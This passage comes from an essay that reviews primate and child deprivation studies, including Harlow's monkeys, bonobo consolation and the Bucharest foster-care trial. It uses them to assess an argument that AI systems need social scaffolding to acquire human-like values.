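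De Waal and Johanowicz suggest that living with a more relaxed species changed the rhesus monkeys' social attitude. The monkeys might instead have learned that approaching a recent opponent is safe, which would make them reconcile more often without caring more about each other. Each monkey's partners had also lived with stump-tails, so the new habit may have lasted because the whole group shared it. A rhesus monkey moved alone to an ordinary rhesus group might have lost it. Testing this would require watching such monkeys among companions that had never met a stump-tail.

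Even so, this is stronger evidence than the isolation experiments provide that companions can shape how a monkey treats others. Both groups of rhesus monkeys had constant company, and the group with more conciliatory companions became more conciliatory. The monkeys were juveniles, so companions can have this influence after early infancy. But a threefold increase from a low rate could still leave many fights unreconciled, and rhesus monkeys may find it easy to adopt the behavior of stump-tails because the two species are closely related.

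### Monkeys raised with dogs

Mason's group gave infant rhesus monkeys a much less similar companion, a dog. Dogs are warm, move, and respond when a monkey grabs or climbs on them, but they do not use rhesus signals. By comparing dog-raised monkeys with surrogate-reared ones, the group could see what a living companion contributes even when it cannot demonstrate rhesus behavior.

In the 1979 picture experiments by Wood and colleagues, the dog-raised monkeys looked at slides more than the surrogate-reared monkeys did and responded much more to novelty and complexity. Both groups had lived in outdoor cages with complex and varied views, so having nothing to look at does not explain the surrogate-reared monkeys' lack of interest.

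John Capitanio and Mason later compared dog-raised and surrogate-reared monkeys in four problem-solving experiments over five years. They reported in *Cognitive style* (2000) that the two groups performed about equally well on most measures, but that the dog-raised monkeys used consistent, identifiable strategies. The two groups had also differed in earlier tests of how well they managed complex social interaction.

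Capitanio and Mason suggest that a living companion helps a monkey develop its own way of approaching problems. A monkey that pulls a dog's tail gets a reaction and can learn to predict it. But dogs also move and provide body warmth. Mason had already found that a moving surrogate was enough to prevent rocking, so movement might account for some of the dogs' effect. A surrogate that moved in response to the monkey would help separate the effect of getting a reaction from the effect of movement alone.

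A dog cannot threaten, lipsmack or wrestle as another rhesus monkey would, so a dog-raised monkey has to learn these exchanges later, from partners that already expect it to know them. Surrogate-reared monkeys without regular playmates grow up socially and sexually abnormal, so a dog-raised monkey could do much better than they do and still be inept in a rhesus group. The dog-raised monkeys' gains were not imitations of dog behavior, whereas the stump-tails' companions became more like the stump-tails.

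### Calls of macaques fostered across species

In *Vocalizations of rhesus (Macaca mulatta) and Japanese (M. fuscata) macaques cross-fostered*, Owren, Dieter and colleagues (1993) tested whether young monkeys learn their calls as many young songbirds learn their songs. They exchanged two rhesus and two Japanese macaque infants between the species. If the infants learned their calls this way, they should have ended up sounding like their foster mothers' species, but their calls showed only limited signs of change.

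Earlier recordings of food calls had suggested more learning. Fostered rhesus and Japanese macaques sounded like the species that raised them, and other monkeys responded to the difference when they heard the recordings. But the food calls of the two species differed in only one measured feature, so a fostered infant had to adjust very little to match its new companions. Both results fit an inherited set of calls that experience can alter in small ways.

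Later observations also suggest that monkeys adjust their calls slightly to those of their companions. *Differential patterns* cites studies in which the contact calls of some primates were most alike between animals with close bonds. In Japanese macaques, two animals' calls were more alike the further apart they were in rank, which led researchers to propose that low-ranking monkeys copy high-ranking ones. These adjustments are far smaller than the change needed to learn another species' calls.

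Owren and colleagues studied only four fostered infants, so they could not determine exactly how much calls can change. Their result is still a useful contrast with the stump-tail experiment because it shows that rhesus monkeys that live closely with another species do not become like it in every respect, even when they hear its calls every day from infancy.

### Which behaviors followed the company

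| Behavior | Change of company | What the behavior followed |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing one's firstborn | An abusive or nonabusive foster mother | Mainly the mother that raised the female |
| Pushing one's infants away | An unrelated foster mother | The foster mother |
| Holding and restraining one's infants | An unrelated foster mother | No clear resemblance between mothers and daughters |
| Rank | Adoption at birth | The adoptive mother |
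| Amount of social contact and aggression | An unrelated foster mother | The birth mother |
| Reconciling after fights | Five months with stump-tailed macaques | The companions |
| Interest in new and complex pictures | A dog instead of a surrogate | Having a living companion, not the companion's species |
| Sound of calls | A foster mother of another species | Mainly the monkey's own species |

Rank, reconciliation and calls fit well with the idea that a monkey inherits its temperament and its set of possible behaviors, while its companions determine when and toward whom it uses them. Abuse by mothers who had an abusive upbringing fits less well, because McCormack and colleagues found that most forms of abuse are unlike anything in a rhesus mother's normal behavior.

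Abuse and reconciliation, the two behaviors that most affect another monkey's welfare, both depended on which monkeys an animal lived with. Peaceful companions made reconciliation more common, and abusive mothers made good care less likely. But rhesus monkeys already reconcile occasionally and usually care for their infants, so neither experiment produced a form of concern for others that the species otherwise lacks.

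## Apes and children deprived of early care

Companions changed how rhesus monkeys treated one another, but the results may not hold for people, because even closely related macaques react differently to isolation. Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' closest living relatives, and their young depend on their mothers for years. Most evidence on deprived apes comes from animals that hunters, laboratories or zoos had already separated from their mothers, so it resembles Spitz's and Bowlby's reports on children more than a controlled experiment.

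### Chimpanzees that grew up or lived alone

In experiments in the 1960s, Richard Davenport, Emil Menzel and Charles Rogers of the Yerkes laboratories in the United States raised newborn chimpanzees alone in small enclosures for about two years. Like isolated monkeys, the chimpanzees rocked and made other repetitive movements. Some later managed to mate after long contact with experienced partners.

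Kalcher-Sommersguter and colleagues report that captive chimpanzees with mothers also develop abnormal habits. They conclude that Davenport was wrong to think a mother's care during the first year might prevent repetitive movements such as rocking. Rocking alone is therefore poor evidence that a chimpanzee lacked a mother.

Kalcher-Sommersguter, Preuschoft and colleagues (2015), in *Early maternal loss affects social integration of chimpanzees throughout their lifetime*, followed 18 wild-caught adult chimpanzees that a medical research laboratory had kept in single cages for many years. An Austrian sanctuary began housing them in groups in 2003. The researchers compared them with 23 chimpanzees in two Dutch zoos, recording which animals sat within arm's reach of each other and which groomed others.

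| Group | Number | Average age at deprivation | Later company | Sitting near others | Grooming others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-deprived, laboratory | 10 | 1.2 years | None for about 23 years | Less than zoo chimpanzees at first; no clear difference by the second year | Only two did so at all |
| Late-deprived, laboratory | 8 | 4.6 years | None for about 16 years | With fewer partners at first; no clear difference by the second year | About as much as mother-reared chimpanzees |
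| Early-orphaned, zoo | 7 | 1.6 years | Age-mates, then a mixed group | About as much as mother-reared chimpanzees | Less than mother-reared chimpanzees |
| Mother-reared, zoo | 16 | – | A mixed group from birth | – | – |

The early-deprived chimpanzees came to tolerate company but mostly did not learn to groom. Sitting near another chimpanzee only requires staying put, whereas grooming takes effort and benefits the other animal. The late-deprived chimpanzees groomed more, but they had also spent about seven fewer years alone, so the age at which they lost company may not be the only reason.

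The zoo orphans are more informative because they had lived in groups for decades and still groomed less than the mother-reared animals. Many were old, but records made some 30 years earlier at one of the zoos showed the same deficit in orphans in their prime. Kalcher-Sommersguter and colleagues think the orphans missed the chance to learn to groom, since wild infants groom their mothers more and more during their first years. But unlike the zoo-born chimpanzees, the orphans had also been captured, and their mothers had probably been killed. Grooming also helps a chimpanzee make allies, so an animal that rarely grooms may lack social skill rather than concern for others.

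Early deprivation also had a greater effect on abnormal behavior than late deprivation. In the first full year of group life, the early-deprived laboratory chimpanzees behaved abnormally in 22% of observations, and the late-deprived ones in 9%. These habits persisted, but Kalcher-Sommersguter and colleagues found that the most severe forms, including self-injury, became less common over two years.

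Milder deprivation had much smaller effects. In *Effects of Hand-Rearing and Group Size on Chimpanzee (Pan troglodytes) Social Competence*, Murray (2026) analyzed over 1,000 hours of observations made in 1992 of 39 chimpanzees in three English zoos. Rearing clearly affected only two behaviors. Mother-reared chimpanzees solicited more grooming and made more aggressive displays than hand-reared ones. Group size mattered more. Chimpanzees in large groups played more, groomed more often and displayed far less than those in pairs or trios.

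The "hand-reared" group included both wild-caught chimpanzees and zoo-born ones that keepers had briefly fostered because their mothers lacked experience. Some of the group had therefore missed little maternal care, which could hide an effect of losing a mother early. Still, the study shows that an adult's current companions can influence its behavior more strongly than moderate differences in upbringing do.

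### Consolation in orphaned bonobos

Consolation is a much better measure than grooming or play of whether an ape cares how another fares. It occurs when a bystander to a fight approaches the victim unprompted and comforts it, for example by touching or embracing it. Most monkey species do not seem to console victims, so the experiments on rhesus monkeys could hardly have shown whether deprivation reduces consolation.

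The best evidence comes from Lola ya Bonobo, a sanctuary near Kinshasa in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Most of its bonobos were orphaned by the trade in wild meat and pets. Each new arrival gets a human substitute mother and lives in a nursery with other young bonobos, then joins a large mixed group in a forest enclosure. Some bonobos born at the sanctuary grow up with their own mothers.

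Clay and de Waal (2013), in *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others*, recorded 356 conflicts over four months. After each one, they filmed the victim for ten minutes, and again at about the same time on another day, when it had not just been in a fight. For the average victim, a bystander made friendly contact sooner after the fight than on the other day, or only after the fight, in 54% of these pairs of recordings. The reverse was true in 20%. Bystanders were therefore responding to the fight or its aftermath.

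The contact also seemed to calm the victims. They scratched themselves, a sign of stress, 0.37 times a minute in the control recordings and 0.19 times after consolation. Unconsoled victims scratched 0.43 times a minute, but the difference between consoled and unconsoled victims was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Mother-reared bonobos consoled victims more often than orphans did. Only an eighth of their consoling contacts were with their own mothers, so they probably weren't just running to their mothers for protection. After losing a fight, they also made up with their opponents more often than orphans did.

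However, only six of the 36 bystanders were mother-reared, and all six were juveniles. The study lists only four orphaned juveniles. All four were female, while four of the six mother-reared juveniles were male. These orphans were also about 11 months older on average. In this group, younger bonobos consoled more than older ones, and one analysis suggested that males consoled slightly more than females. The statistical models adjusted for some of these differences, but adjustment is unreliable with only ten juveniles, even if they witness many fights.

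Orphans may console others less because they have more trouble managing their own distress. In a companion paper, *Development of socio-emotional competence in bonobos*, Clay and de Waal (2013) found that juveniles who recovered faster from their own distress were more likely to console others, and that mother-reared juveniles recovered faster and consoled more than orphans. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Need a hug?*, de Waal said that some victims returned to normal within two or three seconds, while others screamed for three minutes. He argued that a young ape overwhelmed by its own emotions cannot attend to another's.

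If de Waal is right, an orphan might care about others as much as a mother-reared bonobo does but be too upset by a fight to act on it. Maternal care would then matter because it teaches a young ape to calm down. The study cannot establish this, because a mother could separately improve an ape's ability to calm itself and its ability to console others. An experimenter could test the idea by having keepers help some orphans learn to calm themselves, then recording whether they consoled others more than the remaining orphans did.

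### Ten years of observations at the sanctuary

*Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos* (Kordon, Webb and colleagues, 2024) extended the observations to five periods between 2011 and 2021. Its analysis of consolation covered 61 bonobos up to 14 years old, 45 of them orphans. It excluded contacts between mothers and their offspring and between maternal siblings, since orphans have no such relatives to console. Some of the recordings came from Clay's earlier fieldwork, so the results are not a fully independent replication.

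Young mother-reared bonobos consoled more than young orphans, but the difference shrank with age. The researchers modeled the odds that a bystander would console a victim. Among females one standard deviation below the average age, orphans' odds of consoling were about 39% of those of mother-reared bonobos. At the average age they were about 70%, and one standard deviation above it they were about 1.3 times as high, though the estimates are too uncertain to show a real reversal. The difference also shrank with age among males.

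Mother-reared bonobos consoled others less as they grew up, while the orphans' low rate of consolation barely changed. The effect of age was −0.595 for mother-reared females and −0.595 + 0.597, or almost zero, for orphans. Kordon and colleagues note that consolation also declines with age in other captive apes. As adults, the two groups consoled about equally often, but the orphans had missed a period in the usual course of development when young bonobos are especially responsive to distress.

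Mother-reared bonobos were also more often the aggressors, although that model fitted the data less well. If mothers simply made their young more caring, the young should not also attack others more. Confidence or high rank could explain both results, because a bonobo with a powerful mother can safely approach a victim or start a fight, while an orphan without such support may avoid trouble. But Kordon and colleagues point out that this doesn't clearly explain why older orphans with established relationships still consoled little.

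Most of the orphaned bonobos reached the sanctuary at about two to five years old and had probably spent their first years with their mothers. They had then lost their mothers, often violently, and many had been hungry or mistreated. The comparison therefore measures the effect of loss and trauma followed by good care. It does not show whether a bonobo that never had a caregiver would console others at all.

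The mother-reared bonobos were the offspring of orphans. Orphaned females can evidently raise young that console others, whereas many of Harlow's motherless mothers rejected or attacked their infants. The difference may be because the bonobo mothers had received care in their early years and later lived in a group.

Other studies of ape orphans have had mixed results. Kordon and colleagues report that wild mountain gorillas that lost their mothers formed stronger relationships with the rest of their group. Orphaned juvenile chimpanzees in one sanctuary had trouble sustaining play and became aggressive more often, but another study found that sanctuary orphans were later as socially integrated as mother-reared chimpanzees. Losing a mother seems to do less harm when other companions take over some of her role.

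### Does consolation require teaching?

Infant and juvenile chimpanzees and bonobos console others more than adults do, so young apes do not seem to need long training before they console. *Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities* (Webb, Romero and colleagues, 2017) used nearly a decade of records on 44 chimpanzees and found that those that consoled more than their peers when young tended to do so later as well. These lasting differences between individuals could come from inheritance, early care or both.

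A young ape might also console a victim for reasons other than concern. It may want the victim to stop screaming, have learned that victims welcome contact, or be trying to make friends. Bonobos console relatives and close companions most, which fits both concern for them and a wish to keep useful partners.

Human development may differ, since comforting generally increases as children grow. Clay, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative perspectives of empathy development*, suggest that human caregivers may provide support that apes lack. Adults exaggerate an infant's expressions back to it, which may help the infant recognize its own feelings and tell them apart from other people's. At the time, nobody had collected systematic data on whether apes do this too. The researchers also warn that differences in method may partly explain the apparent increase in humans, because studies observe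 young children's behavior but often ask adults to describe themselves.

### How the Bucharest trial worked

The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in Romania in 2001, is the only randomized trial of foster care as an alternative to raising children in institutions. Researchers cannot ethically deprive children of care to study the effects, so the project randomly selected some children who were already deprived and placed them in foster care.

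The researchers screened 187 children from the six institutions for young children in Bucharest and excluded 51 for medical reasons, according to *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*. The remaining 136 were 22 months old on average. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the team drew names from a hat to decide who would move to a foster family or stay in institutional care. Each group had 68 children. The foster parents received a salary, training and regular help from social workers. A third group of 72 children had always lived with their own families.

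In studies of adoption, families and officials may choose the healthiest or most responsive children, who might have done better wherever they lived. In Bucharest, researchers avoided this problem by choosing at random which children would be offered foster care. The two groups did not differ at the start in sex, age, birth weight or the share of their lives spent in an institution, so later differences between them are good evidence of the effects of the offer.

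Children did not enter institutions at random, so comparisons with the children who had always lived at home remain observational.

The two groups also became more alike over time. The researchers did not prevent children in the care-as-usual group from leaving the institutions, and many eventually moved to families. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* notes that some foster placements also broke down. The main analyses still compare children by their originally assigned group, which preserves the benefit of randomization but probably underestimates how much a stable family helps.

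### Attachment and the timing of care

Foster care greatly improved attachment, a child's tendency to seek comfort from a particular caregiver and be calmed by that person. Anna Smyke and colleagues reported in 2010 that at age three and a half, about half of the foster children were securely attached, compared with under a fifth of the care-as-usual group and about two thirds of children who had always lived at home. Children could evidently form a secure attachment after spending much of their first two years without one, which counts against a strict critical period in infancy.

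Some benefits were still measurable in adolescence. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the foster care group was less irritable at 16.

Children who moved to foster care before the age of two were more likely to become securely attached than those who moved later. But the team randomized only whether a child moved, not at what age, and children who moved later had also spent longer in an institution. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out that studies of institutional care have difficulty separating the timing of deprivation from its duration. Harlow's group could separate them by isolating some monkeys only during their second six months of life.

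The English and Romanian Adoptees Study gives better evidence about short periods of deprivation. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* describes the study's 165 children, who spent between a few months and three and a half years in Romanian institutions before British families adopted them, and a comparison group of 52 other adoptees. Almost no children left the institutions until the government fell in 1989. According to *Do natural experiments have an important future*, this largely prevented healthier children from being adopted sooner, so a child's length of stay depended mainly on when the child was born.

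*Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, while problems rose sharply among those who stayed longer. The lasting problems included inattention, symptoms resembling autism and unusual friendliness toward strangers. Outcomes still varied widely. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* found that adoptees who received psychological treatment or special teaching in childhood tended to improve more, even allowing for how long they had been deprived. The adoptees did not receive this help at random, so it may not have caused the improvement.

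The similarity between the adoptees' six-month threshold and Harlow's results is partly a coincidence. Harlow's monkeys recovered from three months of total isolation but not from six. One monkey month equals roughly three or four human months, so the three months from which monkeys recovered correspond to nine to twelve months of a child's life, well past the point where the adoptees' problems rose. Longer deprivation does more harm in both species, but an age limit found in one cannot simply be converted into a limit for the other.

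### Callous-unemotional traits

Humphreys, McGoron and colleagues (2015) studied callous-unemotional traits, a lack of guilt and empathy that sometimes precedes psychopathy in adults. In *High-Quality Foster Care Mitigates Callous-Unemotional Traits following Early Deprivation in Boys*, they assessed 95 of the trial's 136 children when they were nearly 13, along with 50 children who had never lived in an institution. Children who had lived in institutions had more of these traits. Among boys, those assigned to foster care had significantly fewer than those assigned to care as usual.

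The result for the whole sample depends on how one analyzes the scores. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, a 2023 review, reports that the two groups' scores did not differ significantly on a continuous scale, but children in the care-as-usual group were 7.2 times as likely to score above a cut-off for high levels. Foster care may have prevented extreme callousness without changing the typical child much, or the cut-off may exaggerate a difference due to a few children.

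There are other reasons for caution. Almost a third of the randomized children were missing from the assessment, and the clearest effect appeared in only one sex. The scores also came from a caregiver questionnaire, so they measured adults' impressions of a child rather than what the child did when someone was hurt. A foster parent who has known a child for ten years may judge that child differently from a worker in an institution.

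The researchers also tried to identify which part of foster care had helped. According to NEJM Journal Watch, they had filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months old and scored the caregivers' warmth and responses to the child's distress. Responsiveness to distress statistically accounted for some of the benefit in boys, but warmth did not. A reserved caregiver who reliably comforts a crying child might therefore do more to prevent callousness than one who is affectionate in play but ignores the crying.

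This fits with the finding that bonobos that calm down quickly console others more. A child who receives comfort may learn to manage their own distress and so be able to attend to someone else's. The child may also copy the caregiver's example. However, the team randomized foster care, not responsiveness. An easily soothed boy may both get better responses from adults and be less callous later. A trial that trained some foster parents to respond to distress would test the effect of responsiveness directly.

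Teaching compassion later has not clearly worked. In a second randomized trial described in the 2023 review, adolescents in foster care took a six-week course meant to develop empathy and acceptance of others. Their callous-unemotional scores did not differ from those of adolescents on a waiting list. The course was short and the adolescents rated themselves, so the trial is weak evidence that instruction cannot replace early care.

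Taken at face value, the Bucharest result shows that the kind of care a child receives can affect how much he seems to care about others. It does not show that children without a family develop no concern at all. The children in the institutions were also far from totally isolated, as they had food, staff and other children around them. Foster care changed all of these at once, along with toys, conversation and daily routine.

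### Are deprived monkeys good models of deprived children?

In 1975 McKinney, Suomi and Harlow set out six criteria for an animal model of a human mental disorder. The animal's behavior should resemble the human symptoms, and independent observers in different laboratories should be able to detect it. The disturbance should persist and appear in more than one setting. Its causes should resemble those in people, and treatments that help people should also help the animals. Researchers also need enough data on normal animals for comparison.

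Isolated monkeys meet some of these criteria well. They rock, as some children in institutions do, and the habit is easy to observe and lasts for years. The causes match least well, because the monkeys were kept alone in steel chambers, which does not happen to children even in very bad orphanages. Peer-reared monkeys are a closer match for institutionalized children, since both have age-mates but no parent. The evidence on treatment is mixed. Isolated monkeys and institutionalized children both improved with better company, but the monkeys' therapists were infants that clung to them, while the children had foster parents who cared for them.

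The criteria were also designed for disorders, so meeting them would not make monkeys a good model of how concern for others develops. Two species can share a symptom such as rocking but differ in what they feel for a companion in distress. Rhesus monkeys rarely if ever console distressed companions, and they cannot lack guilt in the sense measured by questionnaires about teenagers.

Stephens argued in his 1986 survey that depriving monkeys had taught researchers little about children. Studies of children did produce much of the evidence that matters most for policy, including findings that monkey experiments could not have provided about how much foster care helps and which of its features seem to matter.

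The objection is less convincing for the early experiments on feeding and touch, which nobody could have carried out on children. When Stephens wrote, there had been no randomized trial like the one in Bucharest, so experiments on monkeys provided a kind of evidence about early deprivation that studies of children did not. The Bucharest trial makes this defense weaker for new experiments than for the old ones.

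The historian of science Marga Vicedo argues that Harlow's data did not support the emphasis that Bowlby and many later writers placed on the mother. They cited Harlow as evidence that a child's emotional health depends on its tie to its mother. But infant monkeys that became attached to cloth surrogates still grew up socially abnormal, whereas motherless infants that played with age-mates every day came to behave much more normally. On this reading, Harlow had shown that an infant needs social contact, which can come from others besides a mother.

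The reading that Vicedo criticizes is still common. Clay and de Waal, for instance, cite Harlow's group for the claim that maternal care in infancy is critical for secure attachment and emotional development. Vicedo is right that Harlow's early results do not establish this. But defenders of Bowlby can reply that he allowed for a permanent mother substitute, and that the later NIH trials found lasting differences between mother-reared and peer-reared monkeys.

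The Bucharest results also suggest that age-mates do less for children than for rhesus monkeys. The children in the institutions lived among others their own age, yet those who moved to a foster family formed far more secure attachments. The benefit did not require a birth mother, but it came with a move to adults who were responsible for a particular child. The other children in the institution had not been an adequate substitute for such adults.

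## What rearing experiments can show about how values form

Harlow's isolated monkeys feature in a popular argument about where human values come from, which some people extend to AI systems. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Monkeys that grow up in isolation do not become normally social.
2. Human children resemble monkeys in this respect.
3. Human values therefore form only with social scaffolding.
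4. AI training does not include social scaffolding.
5. AI systems will therefore not acquire human-like values.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 are factual claims. Steps 3 and 5 are inferences, and they could fail even if the facts are right.

Step 1 holds for rhesus monkeys that spend at least their first six months in total isolation and get no treatment afterwards. It is much less true of isolates that later lived with therapist monkeys, and of some other species. Even for the untreated rhesus monkeys, it doesn't explain why they turned out as they did. Biologists were already arguing in the early 1950s about what such experiments can prove.

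### What a deprivation experiment can prove

Harlow wanted to know what isolation damages, whereas Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology, the evolutionary study of animal behavior, used isolation to find out which behaviors develop despite it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), they called a behavior innate if it was constant in form, typical of the species, and developed fully in animals that grew up alone without practicing it. By this definition, a species' song was innate if a bird that had never heard its own species still sang it.

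The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in 1953. An isolated animal still has many experiences, including those from its own body and movements, and some behaviors that seem fixed depend on these experiences. A songbird raised alone, for example, can hear itself sing. The experiment therefore shows only that the bird did not need what the experimenter removed. By 1963 Tinbergen agreed that researchers should state such results negatively, by naming the part of the environment that did not matter.

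Sackett's picture experiment shows only that infant monkeys can come to fear threat displays without ever meeting another monkey. His infants had looked at the slides for weeks and could see and feel their own bodies, so the fear might depend on those experiences.

Lorenz (1965) replied by using "innate" to describe the information that fits a behavior to its surroundings, rather than the whole behavior. A person's hands develop calluses where tools rub them, so the information about where calluses should grow comes from that person's own life. Ostriches hatch with calluses already in the right places, so natural selection must have supplied the information. Lorenz also criticized colleagues who held that nearly all behavior mixes information from natural selection and individual experience. He thought they had only an arbitrary explanation for how often behaviors draw on just one source.

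Lehrman and Lorenz disagreed about whether development can be divided up in this way. Lehrman thought that each stage of an animal's growth arises from the previous stage and the environment together, so it makes little sense to ask which of them supplied a behavior. The water flea *Daphnia pulex* shows why both views have some appeal. It inherits the ability to detect chemical traces of predators and respond by growing defensive armor, but it grows the armor only if it detects those traces as it develops.

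Most of Harlow's results are failures to develop a behavior, which Lorenz warned about separately. *How Not to Identify Innate Behaviors* (Senchuk, 1986) discusses Lorenz's example of a stickleback, a small fish whose rivals have red bellies. If a stickleback that has never seen a rival attacks a red-bellied dummy, Lorenz concludes that it has innate information about rivals. But if it does not attack, he does not conclude that sticklebacks learn to do so, because the experimenter may have accidentally withheld "building stones" that the fish needs in order to develop, or the test may lack something that triggers the attack.

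Isolated infant monkeys raised with a moving surrogate did not develop habitual rocking, so at least one sign of damage seems to come from a lack of movement rather than from something the monkeys failed to learn. The playroom tests may also have lacked a trigger for play. Monkeys isolated for their first six months barely played with age-mates that attacked them, but they did play with gentle therapist monkeys. They took weeks to start, however, which suggests that their play behavior was not already complete and waiting for a suitable partner.

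Senchuk thinks that even a successful isolation experiment cannot prove that a behavior is innate. He imagines a chick that learns to peck at red spots inside its eggshell and, after hatching, pecks at red seeds. The spots form only at certain outside temperatures. An experimenter who tests the hatchling would call its pecking innate, although it depended on learning and on the outside temperature. Harlow's design has a similar limit, because his infants entered isolation a few hours after birth and may already have learned something in the womb or from their mothers.

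Step 1 therefore supports the conclusion that a rhesus monkey needs something in early company, or something that normally comes with it, to develop normal social behavior. This is narrower than the conclusion people usually draw, and it does not establish that other monkeys teach the behavior.

### Permissive and instructive causes in three experiments

The distinction between permissive and instructive causes comes from embryology, where a single protein can trigger the growth of a body part without determining its structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the terms to a 1968 paper by Holtzer and describes how they apply to the mind. Young children judge whether a man is an uncle by his resemblance to other uncles. At around age four, they come to understand all their language's kinship terms at once, whichever kinship system they are learning. They need to hear the terms,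 but the timing and suddenness of the change seem to have internal causes.

Philosophers disagree about how to measure the difference between permissive and instructive causes. One approach is to ask how finely changes in the cause match changes in the effect. A dial, for example, allows finer control than an on-off switch. Calcott (2019), in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, objects that a rival analysis uses formal measures without good reason and confuses the distinction with others. A simple version of the distinction is enough to compare three of the monkey experiments.

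Company was only a permissive cause of wrestling in Harlow and Suomi's male isolates, whose female therapists mostly chased.

Upbringing was an instructive cause of infant abuse in Maestripieri's cross-fostering experiment. But the experiment compared only two kinds of mother and two outcomes, so it could not show whether smaller differences in mothering produce correspondingly small differences in later behavior.

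The rhesus monkeys that lived with stump-tailed macaques provide better evidence of instruction, because they became more like their companions, reconciling more often after fights. An experimenter could test this further by housing young rhesus monkeys with several species that reconcile at different rates. If the rhesus monkeys' rates then followed those of their companions, that would mean the companions' behavior sets how often the rhesus monkeys reconcile.

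Monkeys need company to develop both wrestling and reconciliation. The evidence suggests that companions also supplied some of what the monkeys learned about reconciliation, but it doesn't suggest this for wrestling.

### Social skill, emotional regulation and values

Step 2 is broadly true, since severe early deprivation harms children as well as monkeys, though the details may differ between species. But needing company doesn't mean that children learn everything from it. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the speech children hear is not enough to determine the grammar they acquire, so they must supply part of the grammar themselves. A child's concern for others could likewise require company to develop and still have a large inherited component.

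Step 3 is an inference from social behavior to values, which are lasting preferences about outcomes. This inference is easier to judge if we separate values from two other things that affect how an animal treats its companions.

| Capacity | Example | What researchers measured | How directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social skill | Recognizing a threat and backing off | Play, mounting posture, use of facial signals | Directly, including in total isolates |
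| Emotional regulation | Calming down after a fright or a fight | Distress in a strange room, scratching, time to recover | Fairly directly, though fear and recovery are different things |
| Values concerning others | Preferring that a companion not suffer | Care of infants, reconciliation, consolation, questionnaires about callousness | Indirectly, and hardly at all in total isolates |

An animal can have any of these without the others. For example, a skilled monkey could use its skill to bully. Most of the measures in the last row also depend on skill or calm. An ape that consoles a victim must manage its own distress, and a monkey that reconciles after a fight must know how to approach its opponent.

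An experimenter could come closer to measuring values by giving a monkey a simple choice. One lever would feed only the monkey, and another would give it the same food and also feed a neighbor. The monkey would not need to play with, groom or come within reach of the neighbor. If it kept choosing the second lever with different neighbors and in different rooms, that would be evidence of a lasting preference. The experimenter would first have to check that the monkey understood what each lever did, and would also need trials without the neighbor to see whether the choice changed. Without such results, nobody knows whether Harlow's isolates cared less about other monkeys or were mainly frightened and unskilled.

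Step 3 therefore goes beyond the evidence. Company affects how monkeys, apes and children treat others, but the experiments do not show that values form *only* with social scaffolding.

Step 3 is also ambiguous, so a person who accepts it could reach either of two conclusions about AI. If the company of others only allows values to develop, their content comes mostly from what a child inherits, and an AI system without that inheritance would gain nothing from a kind upbringing. If the company of others teaches values, much of their content comes from other people, and an AI system might get it from a record of how people treat one another instead.

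### How much social scaffolding AI training contains

Step 4 is only partly true of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) describe the usual two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. In post-training, developers train it to hold conversations and reinforce the behavior they want, often using human judgments of its answers.

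Social scaffolding consists of care, play, correction and example. A language model's pre-training data contains more examples of human conduct than any child could observe, including arguments, apologies, advice and descriptions of cruelty. Post-training adds correction. Neither stage involves care or play of the kind that matters to an infant, because there is no hungry or frightened animal to comfort.

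Aydin and colleagues see it as a serious weakness that AI's scaffolding comes late in training, and they consider this a bigger problem than a lack of scaffolding. By the time developers correct a model, it has already acquired most of its skills and patterns of reasoning from text that expresses many conflicting values. They argue that this is why users can often get around a model's safeguards, and why further training can accidentally remove them.

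### Yudkowsky and Byrnes on innate drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects the idea of making an AI kind by raising it in a loving family. He calls the mistake behind it the detached lever fallacy, after a science-fiction plot. A crew boards an alien ship that can pass through solid objects, pries the control lever off the bridge and installs it in their own ship, which then gains the same power. In reality, a lever does nothing without the machinery it controls. In his analogy, loving parents are the lever and the machinery is a brain that evolved to respond to them.

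His main argument is that a conditional response requires more machinery than an unconditional one. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather must be able to grow fur, sense cold and connect the two. Someone who sees only the weather and the fur may think the cold alone explains the fur. It would therefore be harder to build an AI that becomes kind when people treat it kindly than one that is kind however they treat it. He adds that children who grow up hearing a rudimentary mixture of languages turn it into a language with a full grammar, so they do more than copy their surroundings.

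Some of the primate evidence fits this view well. The male isolates' wrestling and the calls of macaques fostered by another species depended heavily on inborn tendencies. Even the stump-tail result is compatible with it, since the rhesus monkeys could already reconcile and only began to do so more often.

The argument is less convincing as a claim about how much built-in machinery learning requires. Yudkowsky was writing well before today's language models, which learn to produce grammatical sentences from text without any built-in grammar. A general learning method can evidently learn much of human culture without machinery designed for each part. He could fairly reply that a model may learn to describe kindness perfectly without preferring it. The disagreement is then about what training leads a system to pursue, and experiments on monkeys can't settle that.

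Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies motivation in the brain, takes a similar but more detailed position. He focuses mainly on possible future AI that learns as a brain does. In his account, human social and moral feelings grow out of innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are evolutionarily old parts of the brain. One way to make a brain-like AI safe would be to learn how these drives work, leave out harmful ones such as pleasure in others' misfortune, and build the rest into the AI. These drives and suitable experience would together produce concern for others. Experience alone would not be enough, which is why a wolf or chimpanzee raised in a human home does not grow up to be like a human.

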